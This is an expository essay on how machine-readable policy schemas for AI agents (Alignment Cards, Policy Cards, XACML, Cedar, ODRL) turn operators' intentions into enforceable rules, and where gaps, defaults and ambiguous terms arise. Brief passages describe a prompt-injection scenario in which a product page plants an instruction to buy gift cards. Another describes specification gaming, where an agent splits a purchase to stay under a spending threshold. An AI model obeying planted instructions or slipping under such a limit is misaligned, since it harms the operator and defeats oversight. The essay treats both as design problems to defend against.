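# How Much of an Agent's Intended Values a Machine-Readable Policy Schema Can Express

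## What a policy schema is and what it is asked to capture

A policy schema is a fixed, machine-readable format for the instructions that govern an AI agent. It determines which kinds of entry a policy may contain and how to write each one. An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that carries out tasks through tools. It can search a catalogue, send an email or make a payment without a person triggering each action. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for what it does. Operators mostly instruct their agents in ordinary language. Some now also keep a structured file of what the agent may do, must not do, must refer to a person and should value, because other software can read the file, check it for errors and compare versions. The file never holds everything the operator wants, and how much it leaves out depends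 partly on the format and partly on the operator.

### The shopping assistant's card

Under the 2026 *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)* from Mnemom, a company that publishes trust ratings for AI agents, an operator writes an Alignment Card for each agent. The protocol includes a readable example card for a shopping assistant, which takes fewer than thirty lines of JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values. Apart from some identification and a commitment to keep logs for 90 days, the card has four kinds of entry.

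Bounded actions are the things the agent may do on its own: search, compare and recommend. Mnemom's checker, a program that compares the agent's log with its card, looks for the name of each logged action in the list. An operator may add an explanation for human readers after a colon, as in "exec: execute shell commands", but the checker matches only the part before the colon. An operator who wrote "recommend: only items in stock" would therefore have permitted recommendations of out-of-stock items too.

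Forbidden actions are names too. The assistant must not share credentials and must not subscribe to services.

The card has one escalation trigger. Its condition is `purchase_value > 100`, and the reason given is that such a purchase exceeds the agent's own spending limit. When the condition is met, the agent stops until a person decides. The trigger needs a condition rather than just a name because whether to escalate depends on the purchase value, which changes from one purchase to the next.

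The declared values come last: principal benefit (the principal is the person for whom the agent acts), transparency and minimal data. The schema also lists two things that conflict with these values, deceptive marketing and hidden fees. A value declaration specifies something the agent should care about but not which actions that calls for.

Even this short file has a gap, because "purchase" is missing from the bounded actions. The wording of the trigger implies that the agent may spend up to 100 on its own, so it should be able to buy a 40-dollar kettle. But one of Mnemom's checks is whether every action falls within the declared bounds, and a purchase of any size falls outside them. It is unclear from the file whether the assistant never buys anything and the trigger is a backstop, or someone forgot to list the action. The same card, with the same gap, accompanies release 0.3.0 of the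 software on PyPI's *Agent Alignment Protocol* page. Mnemom's own service has since grown more elaborate. According to Drio's *Mnemom*, a registry listing from June 2026, it merges separate cards for the platform, organisation, team and agent into one, and takes the values from a catalogue of about 25 defined entries.

Mnemom presents its protocol as a way to make an agent's behaviour visible. The agent logs its decisions, and the checker compares the log with the card. Many other designs put a policy engine between the agent and the world. A policy engine is software outside the agent that evaluates rules and returns a decision on each proposed action. A rule is an entry that attaches an effect (allow, deny, escalate, require) to an action under stated conditions. In the *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a banking-industry standards body, the engine checks every action against the organisation's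 rules before the agent reaches any other system. It may approve the action, require a person's sign-off, escalate or deny. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) has a typical rule, which bars external contractors from reading health data at night. The engine therefore refuses any such request from a maintenance agent during those hours.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) contains a compact formula for what such an engine computes:

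π(I, a, c, x, s) → {allow, deny, modify, approve} × Ω

Here I is the intent, a the actor and its authority, c the capability the agent proposes to use, x the context and s the state of the system. The engine returns one of the four outcomes and Ω, a possibly empty set of obligations (things that must happen along with the action). "Approve" here means that someone with more authority must approve the action before it goes ahead. The same inputs and policy version always give the same result, so the engine cannot take into account anything the operator cares about that the five inputs don't record.

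### Descriptions and norms

The word "card" comes from model cards, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2018 as records of one or two pages that developers would release with each trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* suggested nine sections, including basic details, intended use, metrics, data, test results, ethical considerations and caveats. It focused mainly on performance across groups of people. In its worked example, the card for a classifier that detects smiles in photographs shows that the model wrongly labels older men as smiling far more often than it does other groups.

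A model card also has a section for out-of-scope uses, which Mitchell and colleagues modelled on warning labels for food and toys. Their card for a classifier of toxic comments, for instance, includes the line "Not intended for fully automated moderation." A website could still use the classifier to delete comments automatically, because no software checks the card first. The card would remain accurate, since it records what the developers intended.

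If an agent's conduct doesn't match a description, the description is wrong and should be corrected, whereas if it doesn't match a norm, the conduct is wrong and the text stands. The same sentence can be read either way. If "the assistant does not share credentials" is a description, one leaked password makes it false, but if it is a prohibition, the leak is a breach and the prohibition remains in force. The Alignment Card is a little ambiguous about which it is. Mnemom glosses it as what the agent claims to be, which sounds like a description, but the checker treats it as a norm by reporting departures from it as violations.

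Model cards are also hard for software to process because of their question-and-answer layout, as *Metadata Representations for Queryable ML Model Zoos* (2022) points out. They have no dedicated place for safety evaluations, which is a shortcoming for today's general-purpose models, according to *EvalCards* (2025). Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

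*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a normative successor, a card that states how one deployed system must operate, and compares it with three descriptive documents as follows.

| Document | Subject | Standing | What audit software can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A trained model | Descriptive | Little: links and identifiers |
| Data card | Where a dataset came from | Descriptive | Little: links and identifiers |
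| System card | Risks of a whole system and the measures against them | Descriptive, partly advisory | Little: a summary |
| Policy card | Rules for one system in one setting | Normative | Rules, evidence, thresholds, links to standards |

A policy card is a JSON file with ten main sections. Each rule names a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect, which must be allow, deny or require escalation. Obligations have a separate section. Exceptions need a named approver, a justification and an expiry. A validator program checks the file and rejects it if it has missing sections or unknown fields. The operator registers the valid card before deployment, the running system applies its rules and logs the evidence, and auditors later replay the logs against the card. Mavračić calls this cycle Declare-Do-Audit.

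Most parts of a policy schema are older than AI agents. Attribute-based access control, in which software grants or refuses a request according to properties of the requester, the resource and the circumstances, dates back to the access-control language XACML in 2003 (Route Fifty, 2013). Usage-policy languages such as ODRL set out the terms on which people may use digital content, and documentation cards provided the model for a short standard record that accompanies a system. No single format for agents has prevailed. A September 2026 Internet-Draft at the IETF (2026), the body that standardises internet protocols, proposes a new format on the ground that no current IETF standard handles an agent's spending caps, permitted actions and expiry dates together.

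### From intention to behaviour

Between what an operator wants and what an agent does there are three translations:

intended values → written policy → rules → enforced behaviour

Intended values are what the operator wants from the agent on reflection, including what the operator never wrote down. The written policy is the operator's instructions in ordinary language. The rules are the entries in the schema, and enforced behaviour is what the agent does once software has applied them. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* draws a similar distinction between the task a designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does. A policy schema adds a stage between the first two, the written policy, because operators usually have a policy in prose before anyone writes rules.

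An operator runs a shopping assistant for her household. She wants to have enough money for rent at the end of the month and, when prices are close, prefers to buy from the shop down the road. She writes, "Ask me before you spend more than 100 dollars." This rule reduces her concern about rent to a round number and omits her preference for the local shop, which she did not think of while writing. No schema can restore what she left out, however expressive it is.

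Next someone turns the sentence into `purchase_value > 100`. This drops the currency and applies the threshold to each purchase, though "spend" might have meant a day's or a week's total. A rule can also become broader than the operator intended. If she wrote "no subscriptions" to prevent monthly charges, the entry that forbids subscribing to services may also block a free alert when an item is back in stock.

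This second translation, from natural-language policy into digital policy, is hard, and *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for US federal agencies, does not address it in detail. Language models can now do part of the work. In *QuadSentinel* (2025), a safety system for groups of agents, a model breaks the written policy book into single statements and turns those into logical rules before the agents start. Expert review of the rules is optional. Without it, if the model misreads a sentence, the system will consistently apply the wrong rule.

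People who write rules by hand leave gaps too. In the banking example from Mavračić, a payment goes through if, among other conditions, it is at most 2,000 pounds and the payee is not new. A payment of 1,000 pounds or more to a new payee is referred to a person. A failed identity check is one of several red lines that lead to refusal. None of these three rules covers a payment of 500 pounds to a new payee that passes every other check. The printed rules are only a selection, so the full card may cover this case elsewhere. If it doesn't, the validator would not detect the gap, because it checks that each rule has a permitted effect and that the dates are in the right order, but not whether every payment falls under a rule.

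Enforcement introduces further losses. Software has to supply a value for `purchase_value`, and if it uses the price before delivery, a 95-dollar lamp with 12 dollars' postage passes without a question. Mnemom's protocol compares the card with the agent's log, but Mnemom warns that the log only samples the agent's decisions, so the check may miss a purchase that was never logged. Mnemom adds that "verified" means only that the log is consistent with the card. A clean result is therefore evidence about the last translation, but not about whether the card matched the operator's sentence or the sentence matched her wishes.

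Mavračić recommends that compliance specialists write the card and engineers only make the system conform to it. This spares engineers from interpreting banking law, but an engineer who notices an odd refusal may not know what the rule was for.

### Three meanings of "express"

People who ask how much a schema can express may mean any of three questions, and the shopping assistant can succeed on one but fail on another.

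Whether an operator can write a requirement at all depends on the schema. "Email me the receipt for every purchase" is an obligation, something the agent must do. The example card has no field for obligations, but Mavračić's schema does. For attribute-based rules, Hu and colleagues say expression is limited by the rule language and the richness of the available attributes. If the shop's system does not record whether a seller is local, no rule can give preference to local sellers, whatever the syntax allows.

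A requirement may fit the schema even if software can't decide whether it is met. Software can compare a price with 100 using arithmetic, but the card also contains the term "hidden fees". Deciding whether a checkout page hides a fee requires reading the page and making a judgement, on which two careful people might differ. Mnemom's checker attempts a judgement about meaning in one place, where it scores the similarity between the log and the card from 0 to 1 and issues a warning below 0.50. Unlike a comparison of two numbers, that score can be wrong about meaning.

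A condition can be evaluated correctly and still fail to match what the operator wanted. Suppose the assistant may buy things, and it places a 180-dollar order as two orders of 90 dollars. The condition is correctly false both times, but the operator has still spent 180 dollars that she expected to hear about first. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This can happen even if the assistant isn't trying to evade the condition, for example if each of two shops had the better price on half of the order.

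The spending limit is easy to write and check, but it only roughly captures what she wanted. "No hidden fees" is very close to what she wanted, but software can check it only by making a judgement that may be mistaken. A general claim that a schema "can express" a policy is hard to assess without knowing which of these difficulties its author has dealt with. Mavračić concludes that operators can express compliance as executable policy, citing a set of cards for banking, clinical triage and defence planning that the validator accepts. Those cards are good evidence that people can write such rules, but not that the bank's risk score is right or that the bank would want to stop the particular payments its rules stop.

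## How permissions and prohibitions decide a request

The answer to a request depends on all the rules that allow or deny it, on what the software does when no rule applies, and on which rule prevails when two disagree. XACML is an access-control language from 2003, maintained by the standards body OASIS. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) covers each of these situations and explains a decision step by step. Mavračić's policy card uses the same kind of rule but gives fewer instructions for combining them.

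### From a request to an answer

Suppose the household's shopping assistant tries to buy a 40-dollar kettle. Software in front of the payment tool, which OASIS calls the policy enforcement point, holds the purchase and sends the policy engine a request for a decision. The request contains attributes, which are named facts about the subject (who is making the request), the action, the resource and the environment. Here they might be the household the assistant is acting for, the type of action (a purchase), the price (40 dollars) and the time (Tuesday afternoon). If a rule needs a fact that the request lacks, such as the account balance, another component looks it up. The engine must then use that value until it reaches a decision, even if the balance changes.

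Each XACML rule has an effect, which is permit or deny, and usually a target and a condition. The target identifies the requests that the rule is about, for instance purchases. The condition is a logical expression such as "the price is at most 100 dollars". The engine works out the result of each rule like this:

| Target | Condition | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | True | The rule's effect: permit or deny |
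| Matches | False | Not applicable |
| Matches | Error | Indeterminate |
| Doesn't match | Irrelevant | Not applicable |
| Error | Irrelevant | Indeterminate |

A permit rule whose condition is false doesn't deny anything. If the household's only rule permits purchases up to 100 dollars and the assistant tries to buy a 140-dollar lamp, the rule is not applicable and the engine still has neither a permit nor a deny.

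Missing facts can keep a rule from applying in the same way. Suppose a rule denies purchases from sellers whose status is "blocked", and the shop reports no status for one seller. By default, XACML treats the missing status as an empty collection, so the rule's target doesn't match and the prohibition has no effect. If the policy author marks the status as required, the result is instead indeterminate, which at least shows that something went wrong.

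The policy as a whole also evaluates to permit, deny, not applicable or indeterminate. The enforcement point allows the purchase on a permit, provided it can carry out any obligations attached to the decision, and blocks it on a deny. The standard describes three kinds of enforcement point, which differ in how they handle the other two results. One blocks the purchase, another allows it, and the standard does not define what the basic kind does.

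OASIS strongly recommends treating "not applicable" as a deny. It gives the example of web servers, many of which treat it as a permit. The same web address can be spelled several ways, so a rule written for one spelling may not match another, and these servers would then grant access. An agent's tools raise the same problem. A rule against the action "subscribe" won't match a tool called "start_free_trial", even if the trial turns into a subscription after a month.

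The standard is not quite consistent on this point. Its section on enforcement points allows one type to let unmatched requests through, but its security section requires enforcement points to deny any request without an explicit permit. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, who wrote a formal version of XACML 3.0, argue that defining a standard in English paragraphs leads to this sort of ambiguity.

### When rules disagree or none applies

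A combining algorithm turns the results of several matching rules into one decision. Each XACML policy specifies by name which algorithm to use. Under deny-overrides, the decision is deny if any rule returns deny, and under permit-overrides, it is permit if any rule returns permit. Under first-applicable, the engine checks the rules in order and uses the result of the first one that applies.

Suppose the household permits purchases from the local shop and denies purchases after midnight, and the assistant tries to order milk there at one in the morning. Deny-overrides blocks the order and permit-overrides allows it. With first-applicable, the result depends on which rule the operator listed first.

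If no rule applies, these three algorithms return "not applicable" and leave the decision to the enforcement point. XACML has two others, deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny. *Combining algorithm*, a guide from the software vendor Axiomatics, explains that these two always return a permit or a deny. Policy authors may also define their own algorithms. A draft successor to XACML, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), no longer depends on the XML file format but keeps the four possible answers and the main algorithms.

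Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, permits a request only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. This rule is fixed, so every Cedar policy denies requests by default and gives forbid rules precedence over permit rules. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes Cedar and a rival, Open Policy Agent, as widely deployed. Tallam suggests that systems for governing agents could use such a language to judge single requests and add their own layer for decisions that depend on the rest of the session.

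Payment companies have settled the same questions differently. Stripe's *Rules reference*, the manual for its fraud rules, puts allow rules ahead of block rules, and block rules ahead of review rules. One of its examples allows domestic payments with normal risk and blocks payments above 1,000 dollars. A domestic payment of 1,500 dollars with normal risk goes through because the software stops at the allow rule. Under deny-overrides or in Cedar, the same two rules would block it. Ripple, whose software holds digital assets for institutions, gives each policy a rank. The highest-ranked matching policy applies, the older policy applies if there is a tie, and a request that matches no policy can't go ahead.

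A wrong default can change the meaning of a whole set of rules. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) describes a prototype that compares several ways of achieving an agent's goal and removes those that policy rules out. The prototype originally allowed anything that no rule blocked, which suited the first policies Chernov tried. When Chernov tried Cedar's example policies, their permit rules had no effect because everything was already permitted by default. The prototype would have allowed any request that no forbid rule matched, whereas Cedar also requires a matching permit rule.

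### Three rules for a payments agent

The three rules that Mavračić prints for the bank's payments agent show how much can depend on these choices. In full, they are:

- **Allow** a payment if the identity check passed, the risk score is below 0.70, the trust score of the customer's device is at least 0.5, there is no sanctions hit, the amount is at most 2,000 pounds and the payee is not new.
- **Escalate** it if the risk score is 0.70 or more, or device trust is below 0.5, or there is a location mismatch, or the payee is new and the amount is at least 1,000 pounds, or the payee's screening score is at least 0.6 but below 0.8.
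- **Deny** it if the identity check did not pass, or there is a sanctions hit, or a tamper check failed, or there is a flag for a mule account (one that criminals use to move stolen money).

XACML has two effects and this card has three, so "deny-overrides" doesn't specify whether an escalation beats an allow. In the table below, "strictest wins" means that deny beats escalate, which beats allow. "Allow wins" follows Stripe's order. The checks found no problems other than those mentioned.

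| Payment | Rules that match | Strictest wins, otherwise refuse | Strictest wins, otherwise pay | Allow wins, otherwise refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 to a known payee | None | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| 3,000 to a new payee | Escalate | Ask a person | Ask a person | Ask a person |
| 500 to a new payee | None | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| 100 to a known payee, location mismatch | Allow, escalate | Ask a person | Ask a person | Pay |
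| 100 to a known payee, mule-account flag | Allow, deny | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| 100 to a known payee, screening score 0.9 | Allow | Pay | Pay | Pay |

If the default is to refuse, the agent can't send 3,000 pounds to a payee the customer has paid before, but it can ask a person about sending the same amount to a new payee. If the default is to pay, the agent may send a known payee any amount, because no printed rule stops a large payment that passes the other checks. A bank probably wants neither default. Escalating requests that no rule covers would be more sensible, but just adding a rule that escalates every payment wouldn't achieve this. If the strictest rule wins, that rule would also override every rule that allows a payment, and a person would have to approve each routine transfer.

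A human reader can guess some of what Mavračić meant. The deny rule's identifier ends in "REDLINES", which suggests that it should override the others, and escalating location mismatches would be pointless if an allow rule could override the escalation. But an engine needs an explicit rule for which match takes precedence. If it applied the first matching rule in the order Mavračić prints them, it would pay in both of the cases where two rules match.

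No combining algorithm would block the payment with a screening score of 0.9, because only the allow rule matches it. The card calls the range from 0.6 to 0.8 a "soft match", so Mavračić may expect another system to report a sanctions hit at 0.8 or above. If that system's threshold is higher than 0.9, a payment to a payee who scores 0.65 goes to a person for review, but a payment to one who scores 0.9 goes through.

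The rules also differ in how well they handle missing facts. At Stripe, any comparison with a missing value counts as false, including "is not equal to". Under that convention, if the sanctions service failed to respond, the allow rule would not match, because it requires the sanctions hit to be false. If the mule-account service failed to respond, the payment would go through, because only the deny rule checks that flag, and it would no longer match. OASIS warns against "permit unless" rules for a similar reason. A rule that gives access to everyone except credit risks also gives it to people whose credit status is unavailable to the engine.

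The printed schema is abridged, and the full card may close these gaps. As printed, the block for rules allows only a list of rules and rejects additional fields, so it has no place for a default or an order of precedence. Mavračić writes elsewhere that the schema allows explicit precedence, for example by tagging an obligation as high ethical priority, but the printed fields for a rule include no such tag. The tasks Mavračić leaves for later include a formal account of what the rules mean and translation into languages such as Cedar and XACML. Translating the card into Cedar would settle the default, because Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, but Cedar has no "ask a person" effect.

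The missing default also affects how the bank measures compliance. The card sets a target of 1 percent over 30 days for the share of payment attempts that end in a violation of the policy. If the agent sends 500 pounds to a new payee, the payment counts towards that 1 percent only if the policy forbids payments that no rule covers.

Mavračić's second example, for an assistant that sorts patients by urgency, has the same kind of gap. The text requires the assistant to defer to people in high-risk cases. The printed allow rule covers patients with a risk level below 0.6. The escalation rule covers warning signs, low confidence, missing measurements and chest pain in patients aged 65 or over, but doesn't include the risk level. A 40-year-old with a risk level of 0.7, complete measurements and no warning signs matches neither rule if the assistant's confidence is high.

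### What a condition can say

Some requirements can't be expressed in the grammar of a rule's conditions. Chernov tested this on the 49 policy templates in the Gatekeeper library, a public collection for Kubernetes, which is software for running programs across many machines. Organisations use these policies to decide whether to allow a proposed change to the system. Chernov wrote the rules, but the sample requests and their correct verdicts came from the library.

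In the first version of Chernov's grammar, a rule compared one field with one fixed value, sometimes under one further condition. The shopping assistant's `purchase_value > 100` is a comparison of this kind. This version could express only 3 of the 49 policies. Nearly all the others set a requirement for the members of a collection, for example that every container (a packaged program) must come from an approved source. A single comparison can't express that requirement because it can check only one container.

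Chernov then added quantifiers, which let a rule require that all members of a collection, or at least one, pass a test. Quantifiers, a test for membership in a list and a test that text doesn't match a pattern together raised the number of policies the grammar could express to 28. The other 21 needed either aggregation (counting, adding or doing arithmetic on quantities) or general regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. For the shopping assistant, the rule "every item must be in stock" needs a quantifier, and "no more than three items from one seller" needs aggregation because it involves counting.

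With quantifiers alone, an early run of the prototype matched the library's verdict in 37 of 42 cases, and all five errors involved exemptions. The intended rule was to deny a request if any container has special privileges and is not on the exemption list, but the grammar could not make both conditions refer to the same container. After Chernov added conditions on individual members, the prototype matched the library in all 42 cases. The 42 cases exclude nine whose policies needed features the grammar still lacked, such as a quantifier inside another quantifier.

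Rules about who may have access to what were harder to express. The extended grammar could express only 8 of 35 conditions from Cedar's example policies. The main obstacle was that 24 of the 35 compare two things, while Chernov's rules can only compare a field with a fixed value. OASIS mentions a common rule of this kind, that people may read records about themselves. The engine has to compare the name on the record with the name of the requester, and both change from one request to the next.

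Chernov also ran 81 requests through rules for a streaming service and compared the prototype's answers with Cedar's. They agreed on all 71 requests that Cedar refused and on 7 of the 10 that it permitted. Overall agreement was therefore 78 out of 81, but a program that refused everything would have scored 71. The prototype's three errors were cautious ones, because it refused requests that Cedar permitted.

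These figures measure one grammar, and Kubernetes policies may need different features than policies for agents. XACML can express much more, because it has functions for arithmetic, sets and collections, and policy writers can nest them. But the conditions Mavračić prints for the bank only compare single fields with fixed values and join those comparisons with AND and OR, so they are closer to Chernov's first grammar than to XACML.

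A weak grammar matters less if another system does the counting and supplies the result as an attribute. For instance, the bank's card has a detector for more than three payments within an hour, which needs only one comparison once another system has counted the payments. A running total could also help with many small payments that add up. The requirement then depends partly on the counting software, which someone reading only the card will not see.

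### What these rules do well, and what an allow leaves open

Decisions of this kind are repeatable, with the small exception that the obligations returned with them can vary in XACML. Under plain deny-overrides, an engine may skip the remaining rules once it finds a deny, and it doesn't return any obligations attached to the skipped rules. OASIS recommends a version with a fixed order of evaluation for anyone who can't accept that variation.

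Software can also check rules before anyone uses them. Cedar's documentation gives an example condition that misspells an employee attribute as `numberOfLatpops`. A separate schema lists the attributes an employee has, so a validator can catch the error. In Mavračić's printed schema, a condition is a string of text, so a check against that schema alone would accept the typo.

Analysis can find conflicts as well as typos. Chernov imagines a financial company with two sensible policies. One says that Europeans' personal data must stay in two European data centres, and the other says that only a highly trusted service may process sensitive financial data. The only such service is in the United States. If a dataset is labelled as both kinds of data, no option satisfies both policies, and no combining algorithm can produce one. Unless the company analysed the policies together, it would discover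 the conflict only when a request failed. Chernov's prototype records such failures but doesn't check for conflicts in advance.

Auditors benefit too. Chernov listed six questions that an auditor might ask about a decision. From an ordinary log, which contains one request and one verdict, an auditor could answer two of them: whether the system admitted the request and, if not, why. The prototype's record also includes the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice, so an auditor could use it to answer all six.

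For an AI agent, the most important advantage may be that persuasive text doesn't change a policy engine's decisions. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a product page might contain an instruction to buy gift cards, and the model may follow it. But if the engine refuses any request that no rule permits, and no rule permits buying gift cards, the purchase fails however convincing the text was. Tallam relies on this principle and tries to block the effects of an injection instead of detecting it.

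This protection depends on keeping the engine separate from the model. Mavračić describes gateways that enforce the card, but according to Mavračić's project website, the agent itself checks each intended action against the card. If so, a model that has been misled by planted instructions may also decide whether they break the rules. Even a separate engine can give the wrong answer if it relies on the agent to report what it is buying. An injection can still make the agent do anything the rules allow, such as sending 100 pounds to the wrong known payee.

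Tallam says that such a system governs what an agent does, not how the model behaves. An allow means only that the action is permitted. Suppose the bank's customer has paid a builder before, and the agent proposes to pay the same builder 1,900 pounds. If the checks are clean, the allow rule matches, even if the builder hasn't started work or has sent the same invoice twice. The bank could add an attribute for duplicate invoices, but the customer might have other reasons not to pay that the rule wouldn't cover.

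The rules don't help the agent choose between permitted actions. If three shops sell the same kettle for about 40 dollars, a rule that permits purchases up to 100 dollars allows all three. Unlike an ordinary policy engine, Chernov's prototype selects among alternatives, and in all 20 trials it chose an option that complied with policy over one that didn't. Chernov did not test how well it ranks options that all comply, where the operator's preference for the shop down the road would matter.

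Permissions and prohibitions also never require the assistant to act. It could comply with all of them by buying nothing all year, even if the household needed a kettle.

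## What the terms in a rule refer to

A policy engine can't compare `purchase_value` with 100 until someone has decided what counts as the purchase value. If a term in a rule has two meanings, defaults and combining algorithms can't determine which one applies.

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a good example because its terms are public and its users have argued about them openly for years. W3C, a web standards body, published the current version, 2.2, in 2018. ODRL began as a language for describing rights to digital content such as songs and films. Organisations now also use it for data licences, privacy policies and access control.

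### How ODRL builds a rule

In W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018), a policy is a group of one or more rules. A rule may be a permission, a prohibition or a duty (something a party must do). Each rule concerns an action, such as playing or printing, and usually an asset, which can be any identifiable resource. The party that issues the rule is the assigner, and the one that receives it is the assignee. If a household lets its shopping assistant read the shopping list, the household is the assigner, the assistant is the assignee, reading is the action and the list is the asset.

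Constraints narrow the rule. Each has a left operand, an operator and a right operand. In "fewer than 10 uses", these are the number of uses, "fewer than" and 10. The left operand varies, so software has to find its current value for each request. A constraint may also specify a unit, so the household could have recorded that the 100 in `purchase_value > 100` meant dollars.

W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* (2018) defines just over thirty left operands, including date and time, payment amount, purpose and geographical area. People in a particular field can add their own terms in an extra vocabulary called a profile.

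A policy writer also has to choose where to put each constraint. A constraint on the rule itself determines when the rule applies. For instance, one W3C example permits the distribution of a document until 1 January 2018. A constraint on an action, which W3C calls a refinement, narrows the action. A permission to print, for example, might cover only printing at up to 1,200 dots per inch. A refinement can also pick out members of a group, such as the adults among someone's friends.

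### Where a download takes place

*Towards ODRL 3.0*, a May 2026 workshop paper by Termont, Slabbinck and colleagues, tests the language on an invented music distributor. One of the distributor's artists, FancyBand, doesn't want anyone to download its songs in the US. The constraint is easy to write, with `spatial` as the left operand, "equals" as the operator and the US as the right operand. The hard part is deciding where to attach it.

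If the US constraint is attached to the action, it covers downloads connected to the US. That could mean that the device is there, the internet provider is registered there or the server is there. If the constraint is attached to the party, it covers subscribers connected to the US. They might be US citizens or people located in the country, and in the latter case it is unclear whether they must be there when the download starts, until it finishes or when the engine evaluates the policy. If the constraint is attached to the rule, it is harder still to interpret. It might even mean that nobody may propose or agree to the prohibition in the US, which is surely not what the band wanted.

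An American on holiday in Lisbon downloads a song to her phone from a server in Virginia. A Portuguese tourist in Chicago downloads it to his phone from a server in Frankfurt. A Canadian in Toronto has an AI agent running on a computer in Ohio download it from the server in Virginia.

| What ties the download to the US | American in Lisbon | Portuguese tourist in Chicago | Canadian with an agent in Ohio |
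|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the downloading device | Not banned | Banned | Banned |
| Location of the server | Banned | Not banned | Banned |
| The person's citizenship | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| The person's location | Not banned | Banned | Not banned |

Any two of these readings give different results for at least one of the downloads, and the file is valid whichever reading the band intended.

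According to ODRL's editors, a constraint on a rule describes the state of the world in which the rule takes effect, while a refinement on an action narrows the action. This distinction may help an author decide where to put the constraint, but it doesn't help a programmer decide whether `spatial` refers to the location of the device or the server. W3C defines `spatial` as a named area "which is used for exercising the action of the Rule", and a download uses both the device and the server.

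Termont and colleagues propose that every left operand should come with a structured statement of what it refers to and where its value comes from. An operand for the location of the downloading device would then mean the same thing wherever the policy writer put it. Rodríguez-Doncel, Fornara and Cimmino, in *ODRL Open Issues* (2026), call instead for policy writers to be able to attach a spatial constraint separately to the action, the assignee or the target. That alone would not settle whether a constraint on the assignee refers to citizenship or location. They also ask for official guidance on each operand's type and source of values, which is closer to Termont and colleagues' proposal.

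### Bans on combinations and collections

Termont and colleagues' music distributor has another problem. It shares earnings with artists who derive new recordings from old ones, and the sums get complicated when one recording is both a remix of a song and a cover of it. It therefore wants to forbid artists from deriving a recording in both ways. The obvious ODRL version is a single prohibition that lists two actions, remix and cover. But W3C tells software to split a rule with several actions into separate rules with one action each, so the distributor gets a ban on remixes and a ban on covers. If R means that the artist remixes the song and C that the artist covers it, then:

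- **Wanted:** not (R and C)
- **Obtained:** (not R) and (not C)

An artist who only makes a remix does what the distributor wanted but breaks the rule.

Splitting a permission doesn't change what it allows. In one of W3C's examples, a permission to play and stream two songs becomes four permissions that together allow exactly what the original did. Splitting a prohibition, however, changes its meaning.

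An operator might well want a ban of this sort, for example to allow an agent to read customer records and to email people outside the company, but not to do both in the same task. Written directly in ODRL 2.2, the ban would stop the agent from doing either. Termont and colleagues suggest treating actions as events that can have parts, so that a rule could forbid the combined event. The engine would then need a record of what the agent had already done.

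Collections cause a similar problem. A rule about an album applies to each of its tracks, so a rule can't be about the album itself. If someone describes a shared folder as a collection and forbids an agent to delete it, the rule protects every file in the folder but doesn't clearly protect the folder.

### Valid policies without a settled meaning

W3C distinguishes between a validator, which checks that a policy has the right parts, and an evaluator, which works out whether the parties have followed its rules. The band's policy can pass a validator and still give an evaluator nothing definite to compute.

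One reason is that W3C defines the left operands in prose. The operand `absoluteSize` covers the size of an image along one or two axes, and W3C's example limits the width to 1,000 pixels. But a constraint has no separate field to specify the axis. If a policy sets `absoluteSize` to at most 1,000 and an image is 800 pixels wide and 1,400 high, one evaluator may accept it and another reject it. Mustafa's *ODRL Formal Semantics and Grounding* gives the example of a 3D scan with a maximum width, height and depth, where software could silently mistake a limit on one axis for a limit on another. According to *Axis-Aligned Semantics for ODRL* (2026), earlier attempts to define ODRL mathematically don't solve this because they treat each left operand as a single quantity.

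The other reason is that version 2.2 has no formal semantics, or mathematical definition of what each policy means. With one, any two evaluators given the same facts would have to reach the same decision. Bonatti, Fornara and Harth, in *Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2* (2026), list seven issues they met while trying to write such a definition. For a rule about paying to enter a museum, they couldn't tell whether "on Sunday" referred to the payment or the visit. They also found that ODRL, like Mavračić's printed policy card, has no way to specify what happens to an action that no rule permits or prohibits.

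A group at W3C is drafting a description of how an evaluator should behave. The evaluator receives the policy, a request and a "state of the world", a record of relevant facts such as what people have already done. The draft gives the expected results for a series of examples. In one, a document may be distributed until 1 January 2018, so a request in December 2017 succeeds and one in December 2019 fails. Termont and colleagues object that the draft describes the right answers but not a procedure for reaching them. In April 2026, the draft's section on the evaluator's report was still unwritten.

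Researchers have also proposed their own definitions. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025) bases its definitions on the theory of database queries. Rodríguez-Doncel and colleagues reviewed 22 papers, 155 issues from ODRL's GitHub page and 713 mailing-list messages, using a language model to extract candidate items that they then checked. They found more than 30 requirements for the next version, including a way for a person to delegate limited powers to an AI agent, and consider an official formal semantics the crucial one. An official semantics may take some time. *A Future Path for ODRL* (Iannella, 2026) proposes a working group that would run from January 2027 to December 2028. Iannella, who co-chairs the W3C group, considers the existing information model sound but wants a semantic model to support it.

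A formal semantics could settle whether a prohibition with two actions bans each of them or only the combination, but not necessarily what `spatial` refers to. Termont and colleagues point out that existing proposals model each variable separately, with definitions made for a limited domain. Somebody still has to decide whether `spatial` means the location of the device or of the server.

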